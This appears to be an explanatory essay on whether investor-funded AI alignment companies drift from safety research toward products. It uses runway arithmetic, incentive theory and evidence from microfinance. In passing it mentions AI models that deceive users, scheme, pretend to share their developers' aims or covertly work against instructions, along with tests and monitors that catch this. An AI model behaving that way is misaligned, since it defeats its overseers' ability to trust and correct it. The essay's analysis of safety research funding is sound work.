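# How venture-funded AI alignment companies shifted from safety research toward products

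## Investor-funded alignment companies and what counts as an agenda shift

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. This is hard partly because modern AI models are neural networks that developers train on examples and feedback rather than program line by line, and a network can learn habits that score well in training but that nobody wanted. A chatbot trained on human ratings, for instance, may learn to sound right to the rater. Some alignment researchers work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network and why it produces its outputs. Others test finished models for deception, or theorise about what could go wrong with a system that outthinks its supervisors.

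Donors, universities and large AI laboratories have long paid for such work. Since about 2021 some founders have also gone to investors for it. The main companies are these:

- Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to build large AI models and do research on making them safe.
- Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 with the aim, as Conjecture (2022) put it at launch, of scaling alignment research.
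- Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong announced Aligned AI in 2022, and Gorman described it as a way to get alignment research into AI built outside the leading laboratories.
- Leap Labs began in 2023 with a plan for interpretability tools that would work on any model.
- Apollo Research also dates from 2023, when it was a nonprofit project to test AI models for deception; it became a company only in 2026.
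- Goodfire started in San Francisco in 2024 to turn interpretability research into tools for developers.
- Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a safe superhuman AI and sell nothing before it.

### What an investor buys and what a donor pays for

A donor who makes a grant gets no share of the organisation. The donor usually expects progress on an agreed purpose and a report on the spending, often within a year or two, and the donor's main lever is the decision whether to renew. Nobody has to make a profit. Grants have their own drawbacks, though. Luthien, a small AI safety nonprofit, gave the slowness of grant cycles as one reason for turning itself into a company in 2026. (Another was that the startup programme it had joined accepted only for-profits.)

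An investor buys equity, or part-ownership, and makes money only if the company pays out profits or someone later buys the shares for more. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC, note in a glossary for founders (2024) that venture capital funds typically last at least ten years and that their investors generally wait for an acquisition or a stock-market listing to see a return. An investor may well be more patient than a donor, but eventually needs a company that somebody wants to buy.

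Investors also get rights that donors rarely have. They usually hold preferred stock, so they are paid before founders and employees when a company is sold. *Cashing In Getting Ready for Your Series A Round*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, gives an example in which investors put in $4 million for half of a company that then sells for $20 million. Under one common arrangement, they first take back their $4 million and then take half of the remaining $16 million, for a total of $12 million. Under a simpler one, they take $10 million. If the company had sold for only $4 million, the investors would have taken all of it.

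Investors also seek some control over the company. According to WilmerHale's *Financing Terms & Structures*, they typically ask for at least one board seat, with the lead investor in each new round seeking another, and require the approval of their own directors for certain decisions. Faegre Drinker says investors' separate consent rights usually cover decisions such as taking on debt, selling the company and creating a more senior class of shares. These rights apply to the company as a whole and don't let an investor tell a researcher which experiment to run. Founders can bargain over them. Conjecture, for example, said at launch that its founders had kept complete control.

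A safety organisation might accept such terms to get easier access to funding. Conjecture argued that a for-profit company with products could raise money quickly, and that appealing to many investors would let it choose those who supported its mission. The essay *There should be more alignment-driven startups* adds that more money may be available for investments than for donations. A commenter defending the essay conceded that safety startups might optimise for what appeals to investors instead of for the most useful work.

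Companies raise equity in rounds, usually starting with a seed round, which often pays for product development and market research. According to SEC staff, a Series A commonly supports a company that already has some customers and a proof of concept, and a Series B supports one that is expanding production and its customer base. Although these are market habits rather than rules, they mean that a research company seeking its second round can expect questions about customers. Goodfire moved through these rounds quickly. It raised $7 million in its seed round, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* came less than a year after the company's founding, with Anthropic among the investors. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) put the company's value at $1.25 billion after its Series B.

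Between funding rounds, a company relies on the cash it has in the bank. Net burn is its spending minus its revenue over a period, and runway is the number of months it can operate before the cash runs out. Many AI startups try to lower their net burn by selling software as a service, in which customers subscribe to a program that the vendor runs and maintains. One product can then bring in steady revenue from many customers.

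Anthropic, Apollo Research and Goodfire are public benefit corporations, a legal form that does less to settle the conflict between mission and money than its name suggests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, such a company is a for-profit corporation that names at least one specific public benefit in its founding certificate. Its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The company must report on its progress to stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty (listed companies have a second, sometimes lower, threshold), so the public, whom the safety work is meant to protect,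 cannot.

The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), the company needed capital and agreed to a financing that would raise its investors' share of the stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put getting the best price for stockholders first. It relied on a statutory safe harbour that protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake, unless the decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The ruling should reassure a board that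 puts safety ahead of revenue, and probably also one that puts revenue ahead of safety. The plaintiffs had complained mainly about money, so the case did not test what happens when stockholders accuse a board of abandoning the public benefit.

### Four signs of an agenda shift

An agenda shift is a lasting change in what a company's researchers work on. Outsiders seldom see that work, but they can track the share of staff working on products, what the company publishes, its stated goal, and where its money comes from.

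Staffing is the most direct measure of what a company works on. If the share of employees who build or sell products rises from a tenth to a half and stays there, the company's work has changed. Team pages and job adverts allow only a rough count, because in a small company the same engineer may work on both customers' systems and safety experiments.

Publications show which questions a company's researchers are still answering in public, but a gap in publications can have more than one explanation. Conjecture announced at its launch that it would keep research private by default because it was concerned that some results could be dangerous, though it still aimed to post regularly on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. A later gap in its posts could therefore mean that it had stopped the research or that it was keeping the results private.

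A company's stated goals are easy to compare over time, but they are also easy to change. At its seed round, Goodfire described itself as dedicated to "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". In a 2026 press release carried by VCAonline, it described its aim as using interpretability to "understand, learn from, and design AI systems". Designing AI systems is a broader goal than understanding them, and may be easier to sell, but the new wording alone doesn't show whether Goodfire's work changed.

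Companies also redescribe their own beginnings. In *Our Story*, Conjecture says its founders set out to solve "the control problem". Its 2022 launch post does not use that phrase and refers instead to deception, value learning and other named alignment problems. This may be only a change of vocabulary, but it is a reason to take the starting point from documents of the time. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz make a similar point to management scholars in *Anchors Aweigh?*, arguing that a theory of "drift" first requires a theory of "mission". Conjecture's starting point already included products, so releasing one later was not in itself a departure.

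A change in where a company's money comes from may be the most telling sign of an agenda shift. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019), a theoretical paper on how organisations depart from their missions, distinguishes changes to an organisation's core from changes at its edges. In the paper, the core includes the kinds of customers an organisation serves and the ways it attracts resources. By that standard, a safety company that moves from investors' money to contracts with businesses has changed something central, even if its research staff stay the same. Conjecture, for example, now offers to build custom systems for "select enterprise partners". This offer is weaker evidence of a shift than revenue from such contracts would be, but private companies rarely disclose their revenue.

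The signs can disagree. Take an invented firm that raises a Series A and triples in size over two years:

| | Before the round | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on products | 4 of 20 (20%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Staff on safety research | 16 | 24 |
| Safety researchers whose work no customer pays for | 16 | 9 |
| Safety papers a year | 8 | 12 |
| Stated goal | Make advanced AI safe | The same |
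| Who pays | Investors | Investors, and banks that buy a monitoring tool |

Product staff have grown from a fifth of the company to three fifths, as a critic can point out, though the founders can correctly answer that the safety team has also grown by half and publishes more than ever. Both might overlook the third row, which shows that fifteen of the safety researchers now work on problems that the monitoring tool raises, while unsold research (safety work that no customer pays for, whatever its value to the public) has shrunk from sixteen people to nine. Whether that is a loss depends on what those fifteen researchers are learning.

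Apollo Research is a real case of this kind. When it became a public benefit corporation, Apollo Research (2026) announced a separate product team and, in the same post, more investment in research, model testing and governance. Four months later, its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents as they work, along with plans for better tests of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. Apollo Research also had a governance team working on how people might lose control of AI. Product work has clearly begun there, but establishing whether it is displacing other work would require head counts by team over several years.

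### Three meanings of "drift"

Strictly defined, drift is an agenda shift caused by money or convenience rather than by evidence about what reduces risk. People who accuse a safety company of drift often use the word more loosely. They may mean that the company changed its topic, that its motives changed, or that its work no longer makes AI much safer, and any one of these can be true without the others.

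A change of topic is the easiest shift to show. The evidence is the four signs, taken from dated records and moving in the same direction for a year or more. Grimes and colleagues cite research on a similar shift in microfinance, where lenders that set out to serve the poor make larger loans and so end up with wealthier clients. Loan size can be tracked through a lender's ledger. Even so, a larger loan might go to the same poor borrower, whose business has grown. Similarly, a safety researcher who moves to a product team might keep working on the same research question.

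Motive is much harder to establish. Grimes and colleagues define mission drift as a break that audiences perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. In their account, audiences judge separately whether the organisation is being authentic and whether it is responding sensibly to a changed world, so the same move can look bad on one count and good on the other. They also propose that a well-coordinated change tends to look more authentic, partly because leaders announce it as building on what came before. If they are right, a polished public explanation is poor evidence of motive, because a sincere company and an opportunistic one would both write it.

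Better evidence of a company's reasons would predate the decision. Internal notes recording that a line of research had failed, or a founder's earlier statement of what result would make the company change course, would suggest that research drove the change. Board papers that discuss the change only in terms of the next funding round would suggest that money did. Timing is less helpful. Grimes and colleagues argue that core changes are more likely when money is short, because the organisation depends on outsiders, and also when money is plentiful, because discipline slackens. These propositions are untested, but if they are roughly correct, shifts would be expected soon after both funding crises and huge rounds, so neither date proves that money was the reason. A shortage of cash could well also force a decision that the research results already favoured.

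Whether a company's work has lost safety value depends on its effects outside the company, so studying the company's image or sincerity cannot settle the question. Relevant evidence includes whether other developers used the earlier research, and whether independent tests find customers' systems safer with the new product than without it. An assessment would also have to count any capabilities externality, an unintended contribution to more powerful AI by work done for another purpose. The hardest part is determining what the abandoned research would have produced and whether somebody else has since taken it up. A firm that drops a stalled theory to earn revenue, and then sells a monitor that catches AI agents misbehaving, may have done more for safety as a result. A firm can also lose most of its safety value without any agenda shift, if it keeps its topic and principles but its methods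 no longer work on newer AI models.

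## How cash, burn and the next funding round shape research priorities

When a safety company takes investors' money, it usually has to raise more before its research is finished. Founders can estimate the date from two figures they know when they choose their first projects, the cash in the bank and the net burn:

runway in months = cash ÷ monthly net burn

A hypothetical firm has $10 million in cash, 20 staff and no revenue. It spends $5 million a year, so its cash will last 24 months. The founders want to close their next funding round with six months of cash left, because a company about to miss payroll has to accept almost any terms. If raising a round takes six months, they must start pitching at month 12 to close by month 18, so anything they want to show investors has to exist within a year.

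The founders have to choose their projects even earlier. If it takes nine months to build a tool and sign up a first customer, the work has to start by month three. Suppose a researcher proposes a four-year study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A team of five would cost $1.25 million a year, and at month 12 they would be a quarter of the way through, perhaps with nothing to show. A test that catches a current model deceiving its users could produce a result in six months. The founders might put off the four-year study even if they thought it more valuable and no investor had asked them to delay it.

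A year is also short by market standards. According to Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data*, only about 14–17% of startups reach a Series A within 24 months of their seed round, compared with around 30% in the boom years. The median gap between the two rounds was about 1.9 years in late 2025, so a firm that has to close its Series A by month 18 must be faster than the typical company that raises one. These figures cover startups in general, and safety companies may do better or worse. Waiting is also risky. In *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down* (2026), Peter Walker, who runs the data team at Carta, whose software tracks startup ownership, found that the gaps were shrinking. But he observed that investors seemed more interested in new AI companies than in those that had raised a seed round four years earlier.

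### What revenue adds and what it costs in research

Revenue of $1 million a year would cut the invented firm's net burn to $4 million and extend its runway to 30 months. The founders could then start pitching at month 18 instead of month 12. This assumes customers pay from the first day. If they start paying only after a year, the runway is 27 months.

Some of the staff have to work on earning that revenue. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 20 staff start as researchers, each costing $250,000 a year, and that seven of them move to a product. The table compares this with keeping everyone on research and with running a smaller firm that has no product.

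| | 20 researchers | 13 researchers, 7 on a product | 13 researchers, no product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly costs | $5M | $5M | $3.25M |
| Yearly revenue | $0 | $1M | $0 |
| Runway | 24 months | 30 months | 37 months |
| Time before pitching starts | 12 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| Researcher-years before pitching starts | 20 | 19.5 | 27 |
| Researcher-years over the whole runway | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |

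The firm with a product does almost as much research before it starts pitching as the firm without one, but takes six months longer to do it. Over the whole runway, it does about a fifth less. Its seven product staff cost $1.75 million a year and bring in $1 million, so for now the product uses money that could have paid for research. The stronger reason to build the product is to have a customer to show the next investor. If the founders only wanted to make their cash last, they would do better to shrink the firm.

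### What the next investor needs to believe

An investor who pays $10 million for 20% of a company values the company at $50 million. This hypothetical round falls between the median seed round and the median Series A for software startups. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) gives medians of $4.1 million raised at a valuation of $24.3 million for a seed round, and $14.4 million at $80 million for a Series A.

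Venture investors look for investments that could return many times their money because they expect many of their companies to fail. If a fund puts equal sums into ten companies and nine become worthless, the tenth must return ten times the amount invested in it for the fund to break even. If that amount was $10 million and the fund still owns 20% of the company, the company must be worth $500 million for the fund's stake to be worth $100 million.

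The investor will probably own less by then, because each later round creates new shares and so dilutes the investor's stake. If the company sells 18% of itself in the next round and 12% in the one after, which are Walker's medians for Series A and Series B, the investor's 20% shrinks to about 14.4%, and the company has to be worth about $693 million.

The revenue this requires depends on the multiple a buyer will pay. At an assumed ten times yearly revenue, a $500 million company needs sales of $50 million a year and a $693 million company needs about $69 million. If each customer pays $250,000 a year, the $500 million company needs 200 customers. To reach $50 million from $1 million in seven years, its sales would have to grow by about 75% a year. A buyer who expected fast growth might pay 25 times revenue, which would lower the $500 million company's target to $20 million.

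The need to attract investors affects which products a safety company builds, as well as whether it builds one. A contract to check one bank's AI models could pay several salaries, but it would not convince many investors that the company could be worth $500 million. They might be convinced by a monitoring program that the company can sell to hundreds of businesses.

Investors consider more than sales. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and found that they gave somewhat more weight to the management team than to business characteristics such as the product or technology. A group of well-known researchers may therefore raise money before it has a customer. But investors still have to sell their shares one day, so a strong team may only delay questions about revenue.

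### Why voting control does not remove the pressure

Conjecture's founders kept complete control at launch. Founders who hold all the votes can refuse to sell the company and can keep a research project their investors dislike, but they cannot make anyone buy new shares. The invented firm has $5 million left at month 12. If nobody invests, its founders can keep all 20 staff for another year or ten of them for two years.

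Founders benefit more from control when investors are competing to invest, because they can then turn down investors who want a different kind of company. Conditions have recently moved in that direction. According to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), the share of down rounds, in which a company sells shares for less than in its previous round, has fallen from a peak of 22% in 2023 to below 12%. But that figure can only cover companies that raised a round, and a founder planning a long research project also has to worry about raising nothing.

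### Rewarding what can be measured

Revenue is much easier to measure than progress on alignment, which makes it harder for founders to persuade investors with good research alone. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of problem, in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be the better choice even when good measures of the tested skills are available.

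In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost that depends on the effort. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. If the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, and the worker puts some effort into both, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of the other. The second bracket allows for the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the error in the measurement (σ²).

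With perfect measurement, σ² is zero, so only the first bracket matters. Suppose a little more effort is worth $4 on the measured task and $6 on the unmeasured one, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. The best bonus is then $4 − 0.5 × $6 = $1. If the tasks did not compete for the worker's effort, the best bonus would be $4. If effort on the unmeasured task were worth $10 instead of $6, the best bonus would be negative, so the employer would want to discourage the measured work.

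Holmstrom and Milgrom get a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. The builder cares only about the total amount of effort, and finds an hour of hurrying no harder than an hour of careful work. Any bonus for finishing on time therefore leads the builder to put all the effort into speed, and a job done with no care is worthless. With a fixed fee, a builder who is willing to do a certain amount of work anyway has no reason to prefer one task to the other and will divide the time as the owner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder does not mind risk.

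This proof assumes that the tasks compete for the same limited attention, and that the worker will do some work without a bonus and, pay aside, does not care which task gets done. In the model, the worker chooses once how to divide the effort, and the bonus rises linearly with measured output. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model best suited to analyzing pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, so applying it to a company's research agenda over several years is questionable.

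Even so, the comparison is useful. A safety company's revenue is like the teacher's measured task, its effect on the risk from future AI is like the unmeasured task, and its next funding round is like the bonus. The company may be worse placed than the teacher, because a school wants curious pupils and can pay a fixed salary instead of a bonus to encourage that. An investor who wants only a financial return has no reason to weaken the reward for revenue.

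Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer does better to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A safety company could do this by setting up a separate product team, but the product and research teams would still depend on the same funding round.

### When staff care about the mission

If the two tasks instead help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus for the measured task goes up. For example, a company that sells a monitoring tool might see failures in its customers' systems that its safety researchers would never have produced in a laboratory. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that no bonus is needed if the worker has the same objective as the employer. Many people who join a safety company care a good deal about which task they do, and they may keep doing the unrewarded one.

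In *Revenue Drift, Incentives, and Effort Allocation in Social Enterprises*, Vladasel, Parker and colleagues (2022) tested how strongly people respond to money by asking 708 people in the UK to imagine working for a company with both a social and a commercial goal. Each participant had 15 sliders on a screen. Moving a slider to one position earned £1 for a charity the participant had chosen, and moving it to another could earn the participant a bonus. The researchers randomly set that bonus at nothing, 25p, 50p or £1.

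Without a bonus, participants put more than 70% of their effort into the charity task. With any bonus, they split their effort roughly equally, and a larger bonus made no clear difference. A follow-up experiment with a £2 bonus gave a similar result. Both shifts were smaller than the complete shift the classic model predicts. The company's stated purpose seems to have mattered too, since participants gave the charity task only about 30% of their effort when an ordinary for-profit company offered the same £1 bonus.

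Bonuses also changed who wanted to work at the social enterprise. When participants could choose between a for-profit company, a nonprofit and the social enterprise, 28.8% chose the social enterprise if it paid no bonus and 71.4% if it paid £1. Those who chose it at £1 scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on social motivation than those who chose it without a bonus. The effect is small, but it might be larger at a safety company that hires for its products over several years than in an experiment lasting about 20 minutes.

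The result is encouraging for safety companies, but the experiment has a major limitation. Participants knew that every correctly placed slider sent exactly £1 to charity, so the experiment did not test whether people keep choosing to do good over earning money when nobody can tell if their work is helping, as often happens in alignment research.

Vladasel and colleagues were worried about the opposite problem, which they call revenue drift, where staff neglect the income that keeps a social enterprise going. Between 30% and 40% of the participants offered no bonus did only charity work. A safety company staffed entirely by such people could stay true to its mission and still run out of money.

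### Whether a grant would change the choice

A $10 million grant would give the hypothetical firm the same 24 months. If the funder took six months to decide on a renewal and the firm wanted the same reserve, its researchers would still have only a year to produce results. But the firm would not need to be worth $500 million. The funder could renew the grant because it thought the research was reducing risk, even if no customer would ever pay for it.

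To do that, the funder has to be able to judge the research. Outsiders find it hard to assess a half-finished theory, but researchers can easily report a published paper or a test that other laboratories have adopted. Researchers who depend on renewal therefore have a reason to prefer projects that a funder can understand, and the four-year study could be as hard to defend to a donor at month 12 as to an investor. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* argues more generally, from theory and earlier studies, that high dependence on a resource provider can lead to mission drift. A single large donor would fit that description. Grants probably leave more room than equity for unsold research, though mainly for research whose progress a funder can follow.

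### Evidence from organisations that changed funders

Enough microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people without access to banks, have gone through this change for researchers to study it. Many began as nonprofits funded by donations and later became companies with shareholders, partly to raise capital for growth. *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) followed 66 of them using data from 1993 to 2011. For interest rates and costs, it used each lender's record before the change to predict what would have happened without it, then compared that prediction with the actual results.

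The average loan rose from $566 before the change to $1,368 after it, jumping sharply in the year of the change and the year after. Borrowers also seem to have paid less. The lenders' yield on their loans, which roughly tracks the interest they charge, fell from 39.5% to 33.6%, and D'Espallier and colleagues attribute 3.9 percentage points of that fall to the change. They had no control group, and their loan-size figures only compare before and after. They say mission drift "cannot be ruled out", but that the lenders may also have added wealthier clients while keeping their poor ones.

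According to a summary by MicroCapital, a 2008 report by Women's World Banking, a nonprofit that supports microfinance for women, compared 27 lenders in the five years after they became regulated financial institutions with 25 that had not commercialised. At the lenders that changed, the share of clients who were women fell from 88% to 60%, and average loans were two to three times as large as in the comparison group. Lenders that chose to change may already have been different, so the gap could overstate the effect of the new owners.

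Mersland and Strøm, however, used 11 years of data on lenders in many countries in *Microfinance mission drift?* and found no industry-wide increase in average loan size or general move towards lending in cities. An earlier comparison of 132 nonprofit lenders with 68 shareholder-owned ones, cited by D'Espallier and colleagues, found neither group more socially oriented than the other. These findings are compatible with the others because only a small minority of lenders changed form. Selling to investors may well shift whom such a lender serves, but commercial pressure has not moved the whole industry in the same direction.

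A shortage of cash can have a similar effect without a change of owner. The business school IESE (2014) describes five years of research by Tommaso Ramus and Antonino Vaccaro on two Italian waste-management social enterprises that employed people such as former prisoners and people with disabilities. Both abandoned or distorted their original purpose when a financial crisis hit in the early 2000s, and one later recovered it. According to IESE, the research found that detailed information about the social goals was a powerful remedy. Two cases cannot show how often this works, but it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because the information makes the neglected task easier to see. Alignment companies would find the remedy harder to copy, because they have no agreed way to measure how much their research reduces the risk from AI systems that do not exist yet.

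## Which safety work has paying customers and which has none

A company that needs revenue needs customers who gain enough from its safety work to pay for it. A bank will buy a filter that stops its chatbot from revealing account details, because the bank would bear much of the cost of a leak. The bank gains very little from research that makes a worldwide AI disaster slightly less likely, and it gets that benefit whether or not it pays for the research.

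Carol writes in *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay for people starting AI projects, that customers reward a for-profit only for excludable goods, meaning goods the seller can withhold from people who don't pay, and only if the users have the money. Lower catastrophic risk is what economists call a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others.

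A safety method can be worth far more to the public than to any one company that might buy it. Suppose a new method of detecting deception in AI models costs $5 million to develop and lowers the chance of a disaster by one in ten thousand. If the disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, the method is worth $100 million. An AI company valued at $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, because its shareholders do not have to cover the rest, so the method is worth just $1 million to that company. Twenty such companies would gain $20 million together, more than enough to cover the cost, but each would gain more if the other nineteen paid for it.

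One way to earn money from safety research is to sell a product that uses it and is available only to paying customers. Every developer can use a published paper on detecting deception for free, but a company can charge a subscription for software that applies the method. The company then has a reason to prefer research that leads to such software, and perhaps to keep the method secret.

### Customers and beneficiaries

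Battilana and colleagues (2012) explain in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that when a social enterprise's customers are also the people it is meant to help, growth in sales takes nothing away from its mission. Often the people it is meant to help can't be its customers. A school programme may raise a child's future earnings, but the school has no practical way to collect a share of them decades later. The people whom alignment research might protect from future AI systems are even harder to charge, since they include nearly everyone and some of them are not yet born.

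Santos, Pache and Birkholz (2015), in *Making Hybrids Work*, sort social enterprises by this question and one other. As Haigh, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Organizations*, summarise it, the other question is whether a sale creates the social benefit automatically or only with further support or intervention. Together the two questions give four types of organisation, here with examples from AI:

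| | Benefit follows from the sale | Benefit depends on what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Customer is the beneficiary | **Market:** a bank's filter blocks attempts to extract its data | **Blending:** a hospital's monitoring tool flags AI errors that staff then have to correct |
| Other people are the beneficiaries | **Bridging:** a developer's security software stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model | **Coupling:** a developer pays for a deception test, which protects the public only if the developer acts on a bad result |

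The deception test is the hardest of these to sell without losing its safety value. A developer can pay for the test, announce that the model was tested, and release it whatever the result. A testing company that objects may lose the contract.

Santos and colleagues advise founders to choose business models in which profit and social impact are closely aligned and the link between them is fairly simple. This is sensible advice for a single company, and it would lead a safety company towards selling filters. But if every safety company followed it, even fewer would supply deception tests.

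Another option is to sell something else and spend the proceeds on the mission. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article describes Mobile School, a Belgian nonprofit that takes wheeled blackboards and educational games to children living on the streets. The children can't pay, so the founder, Arnoud Raskin, started a consulting business called Streetwize to support the school. He saw a risk that the two organisations would grow apart and considered it his job to prevent that. Mobile School's board members own the shares in Streetwize. A venture-funded safety company that tried to pay for theoretical research with an unrelated product would face the same risk, and its outside shareholders would have their own claim on the profits.

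### Who pays for each kind of work

The table sorts nine kinds of safety work by their likely buyer. The divisions are rough, and a project can fall into several rows.

| Work | Who pays | What the money buys | Safety value left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | AI developers and businesses that use AI | Discovery of weaknesses before attackers find them | Harmful behaviour that needs no attacker |
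| Filters for model inputs and outputs | Businesses that run chatbots or AI agents | Fewer data leaks, hijacked systems and offensive answers | Harmful plans carried out through messages that look harmless |
| Reliability tools | Businesses that rely on AI for daily work | Fewer costly errors and a record of what went wrong | Very rare failures, and harm to outsiders |
| Evaluations | AI developers, and businesses choosing a model | Evidence of what a model can and will do | A commitment to act on bad results |
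| Interpretability tools | AI developers and technical companies | Help with debugging and controlling a model | Basic questions with no near-term use |
| Theory of deceptive AI | Donors, universities and some AI laboratories | No product; funders support the research itself | Nearly all of it, if sales are the only income |
| Methods for overseeing systems smarter than people | Mostly AI laboratories, for their own use, and donors | Better supervision of the next model | Problems that appear only in much more capable systems |
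| Negative results | Usually nobody separately | Nothing a customer can use directly | Time and money saved by other researchers |
| Work on slowing development | Donors and campaign supporters | Research, advocacy and policy proposals | Nearly all of it, if sales are the only income |

Security testing and filters have the clearest market. In 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which checks AI systems for weaknesses. Check Point bought Lakera, whose software screens what users send to a model, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which sells similar protection. Irregular, which tests how well AI models can hack and how well their developers are defended, raised $80 million the same year. The three acquirers already sold large businesses protection against attackers, and these purchases extended it to AI. The purchases are good evidence of demand for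 AI security, but much weaker evidence of demand for research on models that misbehave without an attacker's help.

Some security work protects the public from severe risks. For example, software that stops thieves from copying a powerful model protects the people they could have used it to harm. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, writes in *The case for AGI safety products* that access controls built to stop malicious people could also restrain a misaligned model. He lists computer security among the fields suited to companies, along with evaluations, interpretability, monitoring of AI agents, and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures).

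Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a firm that evaluates those models for dangerous behaviour has few possible customers. Many more businesses would like to know whether an ordinary model can handle their insurance claims. The testing methods may be much the same, but the public learns little from work on insurance claims about whether the next frontier model will deceive its developers.

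Interpretability tools can serve both paying customers and safety research if the methods work on many kinds of model. An engineer might use one to find out why a model keeps giving a wrong answer, and a safety researcher might use the same one to look for hidden goals. Goodfire's funding shows that investors expect a market. However, the need for sales would favour debugging, because engineers have faults they need to fix soon.

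Large laboratories pay for some research on overseeing advanced systems because they need to supervise their own models. An outside company could sell them tools for this, but it would again depend on a handful of buyers, each of which could build its own. A laboratory also has little reason to pay for supervision methods that become useful only several model generations later, or to share good ones with its rivals.

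Hobbhahn thinks market feedback is harmful for theoretical research, because the lack of a business case pushes the organisation to do something else. His examples include agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. He says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits known for theoretical work, should probably not be for-profit ventures. He also warns about research that could support a small consultancy but will never grow enough for investors.

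Negative results are hard to sell even when they are valuable. If a team spends two years showing that a method of detecting deception fails, publishing the result might save ten other teams from trying it. The team's employer gets none of those savings, and publishing may even hurt it if the failed method resembles one it sells or the result helps a competitor.

The companies that could best afford to fund work on slowing AI development are the ones whose products it would delay. Governance research has a few commercial openings, such as advising a company on its internal controls, though Hobbhahn thinks it is too hard to turn into products. Insurance comes closer to creating a buyer for lower risk. One of Hobbhahn's examples of a safety business is the AI Underwriting Company, which creates standards and insurance for AI risks. An insurer saves money when its clients have fewer accidents,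 but only on losses it covers, and no ordinary policy covers a worldwide catastrophe.

### Whether customers make the research better

Supporters of for-profit safety work argue that customers contribute more than money. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* (2026) calls for more people to found such companies, and *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) draws on it. BlueDot Impact trains people to work on AI safety and runs an incubator, and one of the essay's two authors was starting an AI safety company himself. Both have an interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to examine each step of the argument closely.

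Carol notes that a company can get feedback from its sales within days or even seconds, while a nonprofit may wait three to twelve months between funding rounds. BlueDot Impact argues that researchers can keep a mistaken project going for years by persuading grantmakers and one another that it matters. A company with a useless product soon finds out because nobody buys it.

A lack of customers can't show which research should be abandoned, because useless work and public goods both fail to sell. BlueDot Impact says in an essay that mission drift is often a good thing when the original mission was ill-conceived, and some research is worth dropping. But BlueDot also accepts that society needs some work that businesses will not currently pay for.

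Customers give feedback mostly on failures they can see. A monitoring tool might watch 10,000 sessions a day in which AI agents work for businesses. If agents leak private data in one session out of a thousand, the vendor has ten examples a day to learn from. If agents secretly work against their instructions in one session out of ten million, the vendor can expect one example about every 1,000 days, and may not recognise it. An engineer could keep improving the tool by every measure customers care about and make no progress on the rare failure.

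Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, makes a broader version of this objection in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* She thinks donors distort a nonprofit's work slightly, because they usually want to improve the world too but may misjudge how. Customers distort a company's work "massively", because they usually want to improve their own lives immediately. In her view, more money then just moves the company faster in the wrong direction. She advises founders to try a nonprofit first and to consider a company if the few funders in the field turn them down.

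The best reply comes from Hobbhahn, who argues that work on common failures can teach researchers how to handle rare ones. A team that builds a reliable monitor for data leaks may be able to adapt it to detect deception. He points out that since late 2024 researchers have seen early forms of several failures that theorists had predicted, including models that scheme or pretend to share their developers' aims. Customers now occasionally encounter mild versions of these failures, so their problems are somewhat more like the ones that worry alignment researchers than they used to be.

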